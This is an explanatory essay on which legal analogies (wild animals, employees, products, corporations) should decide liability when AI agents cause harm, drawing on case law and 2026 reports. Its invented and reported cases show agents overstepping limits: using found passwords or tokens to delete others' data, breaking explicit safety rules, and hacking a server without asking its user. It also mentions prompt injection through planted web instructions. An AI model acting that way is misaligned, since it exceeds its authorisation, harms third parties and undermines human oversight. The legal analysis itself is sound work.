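# Animal, employee, minor or corporation: legal analogies for AI agents and the incentives they create

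## What is a legal analogy for, and how can one be judged?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, with little step-by-step direction. When such a system harms someone, a court has to decide who pays. Few statutes address the question directly, so lawyers tend to reason from cases the law already covers: a dog that bites, an employee who injures a customer, a child who breaks a window, a company that cannot pay its debts. Each comparison implies a different rule about who pays and when.

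In an invented case, a furniture retailer uses an AI agent to move old customer records to a new storage service. The agent's own login lacks the permissions it needs, so the agent searches the retailer's files, finds an administrator's password that a contractor left in a note, logs in with it, and deletes several large folders to make room. The folders belong to a photographer who rents space on the same service and has never heard of the retailer, and the deletion destroys four years of the photographer's work.

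The photographer could seek compensation from the developer (the company that trained the model or built the agent), the deployer (the business that put the agent to work, here the retailer) or the user (the person who gave the agent its task, here an office manager). The developer can reply that it never chose this job, the retailer that it bought a reputable product and authorised nobody to use that password, and the office manager that they only asked for some files to be moved. If every reply succeeds, the photographer bears the loss, and lawyers would not find that outcome strange. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement of July 2026 from a group with Ministry of Justice backing, accepts it for many cases in which nobody was at fault. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes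 its phrase that "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

### The basic rules of liability

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can claim damages. The photographer has no contract with the retailer, the manager or the developer, so a claim against any of them has to be in tort.

The ordinary claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant in English law must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused a foreseeable loss. The photographer would have to identify what a careful retailer would have done differently, perhaps giving the agent narrower permissions or requiring a person to approve deletions, and show that this would have saved the folders. A claim in the United States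 faces a further obstacle, because tort law there compensates purely economic loss less readily than physical harm. Cofone (2018), in *Servers and Waiters*, notes that courts have used this distinction to limit liability for data lost when a computer freezes.

Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how much care the defendant took. The victim does not have to show what a careful person would have done, but still has to show that the case falls into a category the rule covers. The most familiar category is defective products. A company that designs, makes or sells a defective product is generally liable for the harm the product causes, even if the company was not careless, but the victim has to prove the defect.

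Vicarious liability makes one party liable for a wrong committed by another because of the relationship between them. If a delivery driver carelessly runs over a cyclist while working, the employer is liable, however well it chose and trained the driver. The doctrine applies only when another person has done wrong. An AI tool is not a person, so, as Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* points out, vicarious liability does not cover what the tool does. Anyone who wants to apply the rule to an AI agent has to do so by analogy.

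Agency law governs people who act for others. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, start from the definition in the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of the American rules. Under that definition, one person, the principal, and another person, the agent, both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Computer scientists use "agent" for software that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, whether or not anyone has consented to anything. The shared word makes the legal comparison look more settled than it is. Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to software. They use it as a specification for engineers, a list of the harms that principals have learned to fear from human agents and the goals a well-behaved agent should meet.

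Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, sue and be sued. Adults and companies have it, and AI agents at present do not. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that a court can deal with an AI agent's conduct without first settling its status, because the law can attribute what an AI system does to a company without making the system a legal person. Comparing an AI agent to an employee therefore does not commit anyone to giving it an employee's rights.

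The other term is judgment-proof, which describes a defendant with too few assets to pay the damages a court awards. An AI agent that owns nothing is completely judgment-proof. Lior (2020) builds on this point in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, arguing that whatever one compares the system to, the victim recovers only if the law finds a human being or a company behind it, so the rival analogies are all ways of searching for that party. Lior is right about this, but the party may also be unable to pay, for example if it is a start-up with few assets and no insurance.

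### What an analogy carries across

The comparisons examined here come from a series of posts by Matt Scherer, a lawyer who ran a blog on law and AI. In *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, Scherer (2016) thought Congress unlikely to legislate soon and expected American courts to liken AI to something they had met before, as common-law courts usually do with anything new. He suggested corporations, wild and domestic animals, employees, children and, "on a completely different note", prisoners. Much of the list was older (Lior cites a 1981 article by Sam Lehman-Wilzig that had already reviewed many of the candidates), but Scherer added the rule that each comparison would bring.

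In Scherer's animal example, Farmer Jones keeps a pet wolf called Fang, which escapes and kills two of Farmer Smith's chickens. Jones must pay, even if Fang had always been tame. If Fang were a Chihuahua, Smith might get nothing without evidence that the dog had shown signs of violence before. The harm is the same, but the animal's legal category determines who is liable, on what standard, what the victim must prove and which defences are open. If the law treats the retailer's agent like the wolf, the photographer need show little more than whose agent it was and what it deleted. If it treats the agent like the Chihuahua, the photographer must show that there was an earlier incident and that the retailer knew about it.

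Comparing an AI agent to a wolf is useful in law if the agent creates the kind of problem that the rule on keeping wolves solves, even though the two are otherwise unalike. A person who keeps a wolf exposes neighbours to an unusual danger that they did not ask for and cannot control, and a good fence reduces the danger without removing it. One can argue from evidence about whether a retailer that releases an agent with access to other people's data is in the same position. Cofone makes the same point by noting that something may look, walk and bark like a dog and still not be like a dog for the purposes of a legal rule. On this view, an analogy supplies a baseline, which courts then adjust for the differences, and the best analogy depends on the question. The same agent might be like an employee when it makes a contract and like a product when it breaks something.

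Cofone then scores the candidates on embodiment (physical presence), social valence (how far people react to the thing as they would to a person) and emergence (roughly, unpredictability). The emergence scores show, perhaps unintentionally, that unpredictability does not determine who should pay, although a liability rule has to deal with it. Wild animals and adult humans both rate "very high", but the law makes a wolf's keeper pay for the harm it does, while adults pay for the harm they do themselves. Corporations and domestic animals both rate "low", but a company pays from its own funds, while a dog's victim has to seek compensation from the dog's owner.

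The name of an analogy also doesn't settle which rule comes with it, so people who agree that an AI agent is "like an employee" may have different rules in mind. Scherer took the comparison to mean that owners must use care in choosing an AI system for a role and in supervising it, which is a form of negligence. Lior takes it to mean *respondeat superior*, an employer's vicarious liability, under which the party behind the system pays even if it was not at fault. The photographer would have to show that the retailer was careless in choosing or supervising its agent under Scherer's reading, but not under Lior's.

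The corporate comparison raises a different difficulty, because its best-known rule, limited liability, was an answer to a shortage of capital. According to Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, owners who could lose everything they had were unwilling to invest in companies they did not closely control. Limited liability caps an owner's loss at the sum invested, which let large ventures raise money from strangers. Scherer thought people might one day want to encourage investment in AI in the same way, but that goal has little to do with helping the photographer. The comparison with prisoners yields ways to punish a system, up to a digital death penalty, but no one to compensate the victim, so it is of little use in a claim for damages.

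### The case against arguing this way

The standard warning about legal metaphors comes from Benjamin Cardozo, in a 1926 New York case about whether a parent railway company was liable for an injury on its subsidiary's streetcar. He wrote of such metaphors that "starting as devices to liberate thought, they end often by enslaving it". Jeremy Bentham had criticized legal fictions more harshly, comparing their use in justice to swindling in trade. In Lior's account, Bentham objected mainly that judges who change the law while pretending only to extend it take power from the legislature.

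Richard Posner, whom Cofone cites, makes a complaint that seems more damaging here. He argues that reasoning by analogy directs attention to the two cases being compared and away from the policy that connects or separates them. A court can discuss at length whether software is more like a dog or a clerk without ever asking whether its answer will make anyone behave better. Early comparisons also persist. Lior reports Kyle Graham's finding that judges dealing with the first aeroplane accidents, and with defamation on radio and television, tended to fixate on an old analogy while the technology changed.

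The English statement of 2026 contains a small example of the risk. The taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose AI system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some of its knives will be used in violent crime but is not generally liable for it. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread harm. The rule itself is also limited. Freshfields explains that the manufacturer escapes liability because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation between the sale and the injury. There is no criminal in the photographer's case, since the manager and the retailer meant no harm and the agent itself took the step that caused the damage. The taskforce rightly treats such autonomous acts separately, but a reader who relied only on the knife comparison would get the photographer's case wrong.

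The practical reply to all this is that a judge hearing the photographer's claim has to decide it and cannot wait for a better theory. The taskforce expects English courts to extend existing precedents gradually, by analogy. The American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project its council approved in October 2024, also aims to ground its principles in existing tort doctrine. Dean Ball's essay *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that nobody could design a complete framework from scratch because nobody can foresee the complications, whereas the common law has already dealt with a few centuries of them. Cass Sunstein defends analogy on the ground that people who disagree about first principles can still agree that one case resembles another.

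Courts can also drop analogies that fail. In 1999 a federal appeals court compared using another firm's trademark in a web page's hidden keywords to putting up a misleading billboard on a highway. Within about a year, a New York court was questioning whether the highway comparison was relevant. Lior regards this as reasoning by analogy working properly. A court tests a comparison against the principle behind it and against other cases, and drops it if it does badly.

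The reply is convincing for judges but weaker for legislatures, which can write the rule they want without an analogy. It also doesn't show that any particular analogy is good. Ronald Dworkin's remark that "analogy without theory is blind" applies here, because the purpose of the rule has to come from outside the comparison. Judges and legislators should both translate each analogy into the rule it implies and then examine that rule.

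### Five questions for any analogy

1. Who pays? A comparison with a dog has to say who corresponds to the dog's keeper: the developer, the deployer or the user. If it cannot, it has not yet produced a rule, and the victim pays by default.

2. On what standard? The payer may be liable only for carelessness, or only after a warning, or in every case. Comparisons with human beings tempt courts to ask what the agent intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that AI agents have no intentions of the human kind, so that a rule which turns on intention might let those who use them escape. They prefer objective standards of conduct.

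3. What must the victim prove, and what may the defendant prove in answer? The photographer has never seen the agent's logs. A rule that requires an account of why the agent deleted the folders may be worth nothing to someone in that position, unless the court is willing to draw inferences against a defendant who kept no records, as the taskforce suggests English courts could.

4. Can the payer pay? A judgment against the office manager would probably produce a bankruptcy and a small fraction of the loss.

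5. Is the payer the party able to make the agent safer? Damages that fall on someone who could have changed nothing may compensate the victim, but they give no one who controls the agent a reason to change it.

The last two questions can have different answers, and in the photographer's case they do. Lior holds that the principal is the only party to whom the law can usefully give an incentive. That would be a complete answer if one principal had all the control, but here the retailer and the developer share it. The retailer can narrow the agent's permissions and require a person to approve deletions, but it cannot retrain a model that uses a stray password to get round an obstacle. The developer can retrain the model and probably has more money than the retailer, a furniture shop, but it does not know whose folders are on which server.

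## Who answers for an AI agent's acts under the law as it stands?

The photographer cannot sue the agent, because it has no legal personality. The photographer bears the loss unless a court attributes the deletion to a person or a company, either by treating it as that party's own act or by finding that the party's carelessness led to it.

A Solicitors Journal survey of common-law decisions found none directly about AI agents, though judges have tended to attribute what software does to whoever designed, deployed or used it. The decisions so far concern chatbots, search summaries and trading programs.

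### A chatbot's advice on refunds

The best-known case is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site answered that a passenger who had already travelled could still claim the reduced bereavement fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers could not claim bereavement fares after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price, applied for the refund within a week and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Moffatt got no refund.

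Air Canada argued before the tribunal, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. The case's best-known phrase came from the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, quotes those words as the airline's own. Air Canada's actual argument was odder, and would have failed even if Moffatt had been chatting with a person, because companies are ordinarily liable for what their human representatives tell customers.

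Rivers called the submission "remarkable" and rejected it in a few sentences, without comparing the chatbot to an employee or to anything else. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence in which someone loses money by relying on a careless statement. The airline owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of its site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

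The tribunal found Air Canada careless on very little evidence. The airline gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was using, and Rivers did not consider what tests a careful airline would have run. It was enough that the chatbot gave a wrong answer and the airline had no good explanation for it. The decision formally applies negligence, but in practice it comes close to strict liability for wrong information on a company's website, which gives the company a decent reason to check its chatbot.

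The Moffatt decision would help the photographer much less. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal, and Moffatt was a customer who relied on information from the airline's chatbot, whereas the photographer never dealt with the retailer. The decision also puts no direct pressure on the chatbot's developer, since Moffatt claimed only against the airline.

### Google's summaries in the German courts

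The Munich regional court LG München I (2026) ruled for two publishers on 28 May, in a judgment that became public in June. The publishers did not have to show a customer relationship. In January, searches that paired a company name with the German word for "scam" had produced an "AI Overview", Google's machine-written summary of search results. The summary included claims that the publishers lured customers into subscription traps and sent bills after phone calls that never took place. The system had mixed them up with other firms.

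Google's defence resembled one that a developer might offer the photographer. Google argued that a machine had assembled third parties' information in answer to a query, that Google had not adopted that information as its own, and that it should therefore be liable only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. The court instead treated the summary as Google's own content, which also deprived Google of the protection that EU law gives to companies that merely host other people's material. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* gives the reasons: the summaries are in their own words, they contained claims that appeared in no source, and the victims of machine-made falsehoods would otherwise have no remedy. The last reason is about consequences, since the court refused to leave victims to bear the loss. *German court holds Google liable for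 fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the judges also rejected the argument that readers could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal.

The publishers got an interim injunction, backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but no damages. German courts can grant such injunctions without proof of fault, while damages normally require intent or negligence. The publishers therefore did not have to show what Google should have done differently, and the ruling does not settle whether Google would have owed them damages for lost business.

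Other German courts have since split, at least on the surface. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports a second injunction, from Aachen, where Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's suspension and criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google had declined to act when the doctor complained. But a Berlin court ruled for Google on 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment. *LG Berlin II* (Beckmann, 2026) recounts that a perfume maker had objected to AI summaries comparing its scents with cheap imitations. The court held that Google did not steer the content of the summaries and only created the technical conditions for showing what others had written.

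The Berlin case was about what counts as "using" a trade mark under EU law, so the rulings do not strictly conflict, but they describe Google's relation to its summaries in nearly opposite terms. Whether software's output is attributed to the company behind it seems to depend on the legal rule the claimant invokes as well as on what the software did.

### The written rules on programs that act

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006, states in a comment that under American law a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It classes programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the legal consequences for the user are the same as with any other malfunctioning instrument. At least one American court, in *Mobley v. Workday*, has let a claim proceed on the theory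 that a software vendor was its customers' agent, but that theory treats the company as the agent, not its software. Schneier writes that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them. His further claim, that the law should treat them that way, is a proposal to change the law.

A blameless employer may still have to pay for a clerk's wrong, but the owner of a forklift that hits a stranger's van is generally liable only for carelessness in choosing, maintaining or operating it. Calling the retailer's AI agent an instrument therefore identifies the retailer as the party to sue, but the photographer would still have to prove that the retailer was careless.

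Contract law protects outsiders better. The law firm Baker McKenzie points to the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which defines an "electronic agent" broadly enough to cover today's AI agents. The definition covers a program used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without a person reviewing it at the time. A contract is not invalid solely because such a program helped to make it, as long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law of 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing. If the retailer's agent had bought more storage instead of deleting folders to make room, the retailer would probably have to pay for it.

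E-SIGN does not specify when a program's action is attributable to its user, which is hard to decide when the program makes a deal that no human would have made. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered such a deal in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange, had failed to update some security credentials and lost its feed of market prices. B2C2's trading program then sold ether for bitcoin on the exchange at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted to undo the trades on the ground of mistake, which required showing that B2C2 had known about the mistake. But no one at B2C2 knew about it when the trades went through, because the program had traded by itself.

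*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reports that the majority looked to the programmer's state of mind when writing the program. The programmer had not known of any such mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader who knew the facts would have seen a gross error. The majority's test makes sense for deterministic software, which follows its programmer's rules. But an AI agent may do something that no programmer or user contemplated, and IMDA points out that a company could try to use that as an excuse.

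### California's AB 316

California has legislated against one version of that excuse. AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, as PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) notes. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. In California, neither the retailer nor the developer could answer the photographer by saying that the agent used the stray password autonomously.

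The statute leaves a good deal open. Baker McKenzie notes that it preserves other defences, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault (the share of blame that belongs to others). In the photographer's case these could be substantial:

- On causation, the retailer could blame the contractor who left an administrator's password in a note, or the storage service, whose system let one customer's login delete another customer's files.
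- On foreseeability, the developer could argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent with orders to move some records to delete a stranger's work.
- On comparative fault, either could point out that the photographer kept no backup.

AB 316 also removes a defense without creating a new claim. The photographer still has to prove carelessness, a defect or whatever else the chosen tort requires. The statute does not rank the developer, the modifier and the user by responsibility or divide the damages among them.

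AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the agent did it by itself, but still lets them argue that nobody could have expected the agent to do it. Much of the evidence for the two arguments will be the same. If judges accept the second in place of the first, the statute will have changed little except the wording of the defence.

### Tools, and a hacking law that needs intent

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), promised at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", according to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026). He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had blamed a system for getting out of control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions.

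That factual claim is too broad. Brinsa counters it with the case of PocketOS, a small software company whose coding agent ran into a credential problem in April 2026. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume holding the company's production database, all in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but it stayed within the access that the token gave it, and people had left that token where the agent could find it. So Ferguson may well be right about who should answer for an agent even when nobody told it to do the harmful thing.

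Ferguson's position also has no rule, statute or judgment behind it yet. Private victims cannot sue under the FTC Act, so the position would help the photographer only indirectly, by making companies more careful. The FTC has reportedly opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic after several incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced.

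Calling an AI system a tool can also protect its developer. In 2024 Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented from the FTC's action against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the maker of a product with lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the recipient will use it to break the law. The person who "tells the tool" what to do is usually a user or a deployer, so a rule that treats AI as a tool would put most of the liability on them and little on the company that trained the model.

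Criminal law has a more serious difficulty. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer without authorisation. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026 that this makes civil and criminal hacking laws ill-equipped to deal with agents. In the photographer's case, the agent used a password that nobody had authorised it to use, but the agent is not a person, and none of the people involved (the manager, the retailer and the developer) intended the access. Even a developer who knew that its model sometimes did such things would probably have been reckless, and recklessness is not enough under the statute. The same requirement limits a victim's civil claim for damages under the act.

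The statute works much better when a company deliberately sends its agent into a computer system. Perplexity's shopping agent logged in to people's Amazon accounts, at their request, to browse and buy. In March 2026 a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction because the customers' permission did not count as Amazon's. The injunction is on hold during an appeal. Entering those accounts was part of the service Perplexity offered, so its intention was clear. A presidential executive order of June 2026 also depends on intent. It directs prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI agents to access data for an unlawful purpose, and the office manager had no such purpose.

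### How far does ordinary negligence reach?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Members of Congress have drafted bills to close this gap. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, but few precedents define who pays when an agent goes rogue or how careful a developer has to be (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

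The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is much more confident. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes its view that there is "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to harm from AI failures. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce also considers it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The taskforce's statement is not binding, but English judges will probably take it seriously.

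The exception for unforeseeable acts could be large, especially for developers. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the taskforce thinks the maker of a narrowly targeted application is more exposed to liability than the maker of a general-purpose model, who in most circumstances is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Yet the taskforce also regards greater autonomy as a reason to hold a developer liable. The model behind the retailer's agent is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, so these two considerations conflict. The point about insufficiently tested uses is also a little worrying. The rule is reasonable if the deployer was supposed to run the tests, but if the developer was, it could reward the developer for not testing.

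English law has a few other routes to compensation. Some duties are non-delegable, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, and a party that owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm from an AI even if it used the AI carefully. Where several parties were careless and no one's carelessness was enough to cause the damage by itself, the claimant may need to show only that a party "materially contributed" to it. That could help the photographer if the retailer gave the agent too many permissions and the developer trained it badly. Strict liability for defective products will usually not help, because English law probably does not count pure software as goods. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes, such as a working photographer's archive.

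The Singapore paper is the more useful of the two on agents because it applies the law to a specific example. IMDA convened a group of more than 20 people, mostly lawyers, some of them from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Most of the group thought that contract and negligence law, with some adaptation, could deal with many incidents. The group then worked through an example very similar to the photographer's.

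Alice asks a personal-assistant agent, sold by Company Y, to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. She has told it to consult her before any sensitive or high-impact step. Her card details are in a document held by a cloud provider, Z, whose service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into Z's servers to get them. The hack prolongs the outage and exposes other people's documents, and some of those people have their identities stolen. The agent's written reasoning shows that it recognised the hack as high-impact and would have asked Alice, but concluded that she was asleep and that the class might soon be full.

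A negligence claim against Company Y would face difficulties on duty of care, breach, causation and remoteness. Harm to Z and to the people whose data leaked was foreseeable in a general way, but the group doubted that Y's relationship with them was close enough to create a duty of care, because a duty to them would be nearly a duty to everyone. On breach, Y could have tested whether the agent follows instructions and refuses illegal steps, and the model's developer could have trained it to do so and disclosed where the training was unreliable. Alice could have watched the agent all night, but that would defeat the purpose of having one. Causation is hard to prove because the training, Y's design and Alice's prompt all shaped what happened, and a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of why it acted. Finally, the law would arguably treat the loss as too remote, because a hack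 is so far out of proportion to a personal assistant's work.

Foreseeability is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because courts generally require only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the way it came about. IMDA gives the example of a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. Its owner could hardly have foreseen the theft, but could have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money. By the same reasoning, the retailer could have foreseen that an agent which moves and deletes files might destroy data, even if the stray password came as a surprise. Each published incident also makes it harder for the next defendant to maintain that nobody could have expected such a thing. A few members of the group made a broader argument, that everyone now knows agents are unpredictable, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen even its unexpected acts. That version is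 weaker, because a defendant who knows only that anything could go wrong has no particular precaution to take.

If Weil's sentence covers damages as well as crimes, it is too broad. A retailer that gives an agent broad permissions and never checks its work could face an ordinary negligence claim in London, Singapore or California. Weil is right about the hacking statute and about cases where a hack happens even though everyone in the chain took reasonable care. The Singapore group acknowledged that such cases can occur, and IMDA leaves open who should pay in them. Nobody can yet tell how common they are, because no court has settled what reasonable care with an agent involves.

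More claims are likely to fail for lack of evidence than on a point of legal principle. Some members of the Singapore group thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong inside a trained model. Others answered that courts have coped with difficult evidence before, and the group discussed shifting the burden of proof as one remedy. The photographer would need experts, the agent's logs and probably the developer's training records, and obtaining them may cost more than the claim is worth. If a developer expects few victims to obtain the evidence they need, the prospect of damages gives it little reason to spend money on making its agents safer. When a victim does obtain that evidence, the developer is liable in negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care. Liability therefore gives it no reason to pay for precautions beyond what a court would require, even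 when those would prevent more harm than they cost.

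## What follows if an AI agent is treated like an animal?

The keeper of a wild animal, meaning the person who owns, possesses or controls it, is strictly liable for the harm it does, so they have to pay even if they weren't negligent. Keepers of other animals are strictly liable only once they know that the animal is dangerous, which is why Scherer's wolf and Chihuahua led to different results.

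### Wild animals, pets and the first bite

English judges had settled on two rules for animal injuries by the nineteenth century. In *Applebee v Percy* (1874), Mr Justice Brett distinguished tigers and other fierce animals from those "not in their general nature ferocious". A person who keeps a tiger is liable to anyone it injures, whatever the keeper knew. The victim of a dog has to show that its owner had notice of earlier "symptoms of a disposition to bite mankind". Lawyers call the second rule the known-propensity rule, the scienter rule (from the Latin for "knowingly") or the one-bite rule. The last name is slightly misleading, since a snarl or a lunge may be notice enough. A victim can also sue in ordinary negligence, even over a first bite, because the special rules for animals are not exclusive, as Ireland's Law Reform Commission points out.

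American common law follows the same pattern. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, as provided by Lewis & Clark Law School, makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for the physical harm it causes. The owner of any other animal is strictly liable only if the owner "knows or has reason to know" that it has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and only if those tendencies cause the harm. Otherwise, an owner who took due care is not liable when a peaceable animal suddenly hurts someone (South Carolina Bar, 2019). Both strict liability rules cover only physical harm, so they may not cover the photographer, who lost data.

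Under the wild-animal rule, keepers can be liable even if they took precautions. In Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus (1957), the claimants were a married couple who performed at the circus and had a booth in its funfair. The circus had prohibited dogs, according to the headnote in ICLR's *Behrens and Another v. Bertram Mills Circus Ltd* (1957), but a third party brought one into the booth. The dog frightened a tame Burmese elephant belonging to the circus, which knocked the booth down and injured the couple. Casebriefs' *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus, Ltd* summarises the rule as making a keeper strictly liable for anything done by an animal that is neither domesticated nor harmless by nature. The circus therefore had to pay, even though its elephant was tame and had acted out of fright.

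A deployer could easily be in the circus's position. It might buy a well-trained agent that behaves well until it reads a web page where a stranger has planted hostile instructions. If the law treated agents like elephants, the deployer would be liable. Some American courts would not impose liability in every case. The jury instructions in Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003) require the injury to result from a dangerous propensity that is characteristic of such an animal or that its possessor has reason to know about. If the law classed an agent as dangerous because it can break into computers, that requirement might protect a deployer whose agent only made an arithmetic error.

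Many American states have abolished the one-bite rule by statute. Under section 3342 of California's Civil Code, a dog's owner is liable when it bites someone in a public place or lawfully on private property, regardless of the dog's history or what the owner knew. The section covers only bites, so a cyclist knocked over by a dog has to rely on the older rules. A legislature could write a similar statute for AI agents that names a common and recognisable harm, such as deleting a stranger's files, and lets the victim claim damages no matter what anyone knew beforehand.

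Continental codes show that the known-propensity rule is optional. Article 1243 of the French Civil Code makes the owner or user of any animal liable for the damage it does, even after it has strayed or escaped. Section 833 of Germany's Civil Code also makes keepers strictly liable, but the keeper of a domestic animal used for work or business can avoid liability by proving due care. The retailer's agent is plainly comparable to a working animal, so the retailer could use this exception, but it would have to prove that it had been careful. That is much better for the photographer than having to prove that the retailer was careless.

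### Section 2 of the Animals Act 1971

England replaced its common-law rules of strict liability for animals with the *Animals Act 1971*. Under section 2(1), a keeper is liable for any damage done by an animal of a dangerous species. A species is dangerous if it is "not commonly domesticated in the British Islands" and either its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them* describes the typical claimant as a zoo visitor injured by an escaped lion, rather than a dog walker trampled by sheep. The keeper has a few defences, for example that the victim was wholly at fault or had voluntarily accepted the risk.

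For every other animal, section 2(2) makes the keeper strictly liable if three conditions hold:

- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it.
- That likelihood was due to characteristics that animals of the species do not normally have, or do not normally have "except at particular times or in particular circumstances".
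- The keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, knew of those characteristics.

The second condition has caused most of the trouble. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). One night in August 1996, Hossein Mirvahedy was driving home when a horse ran into his car and seriously injured him. Something unknown had terrified three horses in a field that Andrew and Susan Henley kept. The horses pushed over an electric wire fence and a wooden one and ran about a mile to the main road. The trial judge rejected the claim that the Henleys had fenced the field badly, and Mirvahedy did not appeal on that point.

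Horses do not normally stampede unless they are badly frightened. If the Act covered only abnormal animals, the Henleys would have won, because any horse might have done the same. The majority held that panic was a characteristic which horses show only "in particular circumstances", and that this was enough to make the Henleys liable. They therefore had to pay, by three votes to two, even though, as Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* notes, they had fenced the horses adequately and had not been negligent.

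Judges have disliked the result ever since. The lead judgment in the Court of Appeal's *Turnbull v Warrener* (2012) called the drafting of section 2(2) "grotesque" and preferred Lord Scott's dissent in *Mirvahedy*, which would have limited strict liability to abnormal characteristics that the keeper knew about. The government consulted on reform in 2009, but no legislation followed (Mulheron 2016, *Liability for Animals*). If the Act were copied for AI agents, the first change should probably be to leave out section 2(2)(b).

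The policy behind the majority's result is easier to defend than the drafting. Estates Gazette expected the ruling to make horse keepers take even greater precautions, which is what strict liability is meant to do when keepers would not be liable in negligence. It also expected their insurance to cost more, and a broker quoted in Horse & Hound's *Lords rule on owner liability* feared that insurers might leave the market. Lord Nicholls thought both sides had respectable arguments and that the choice was for Parliament.

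### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

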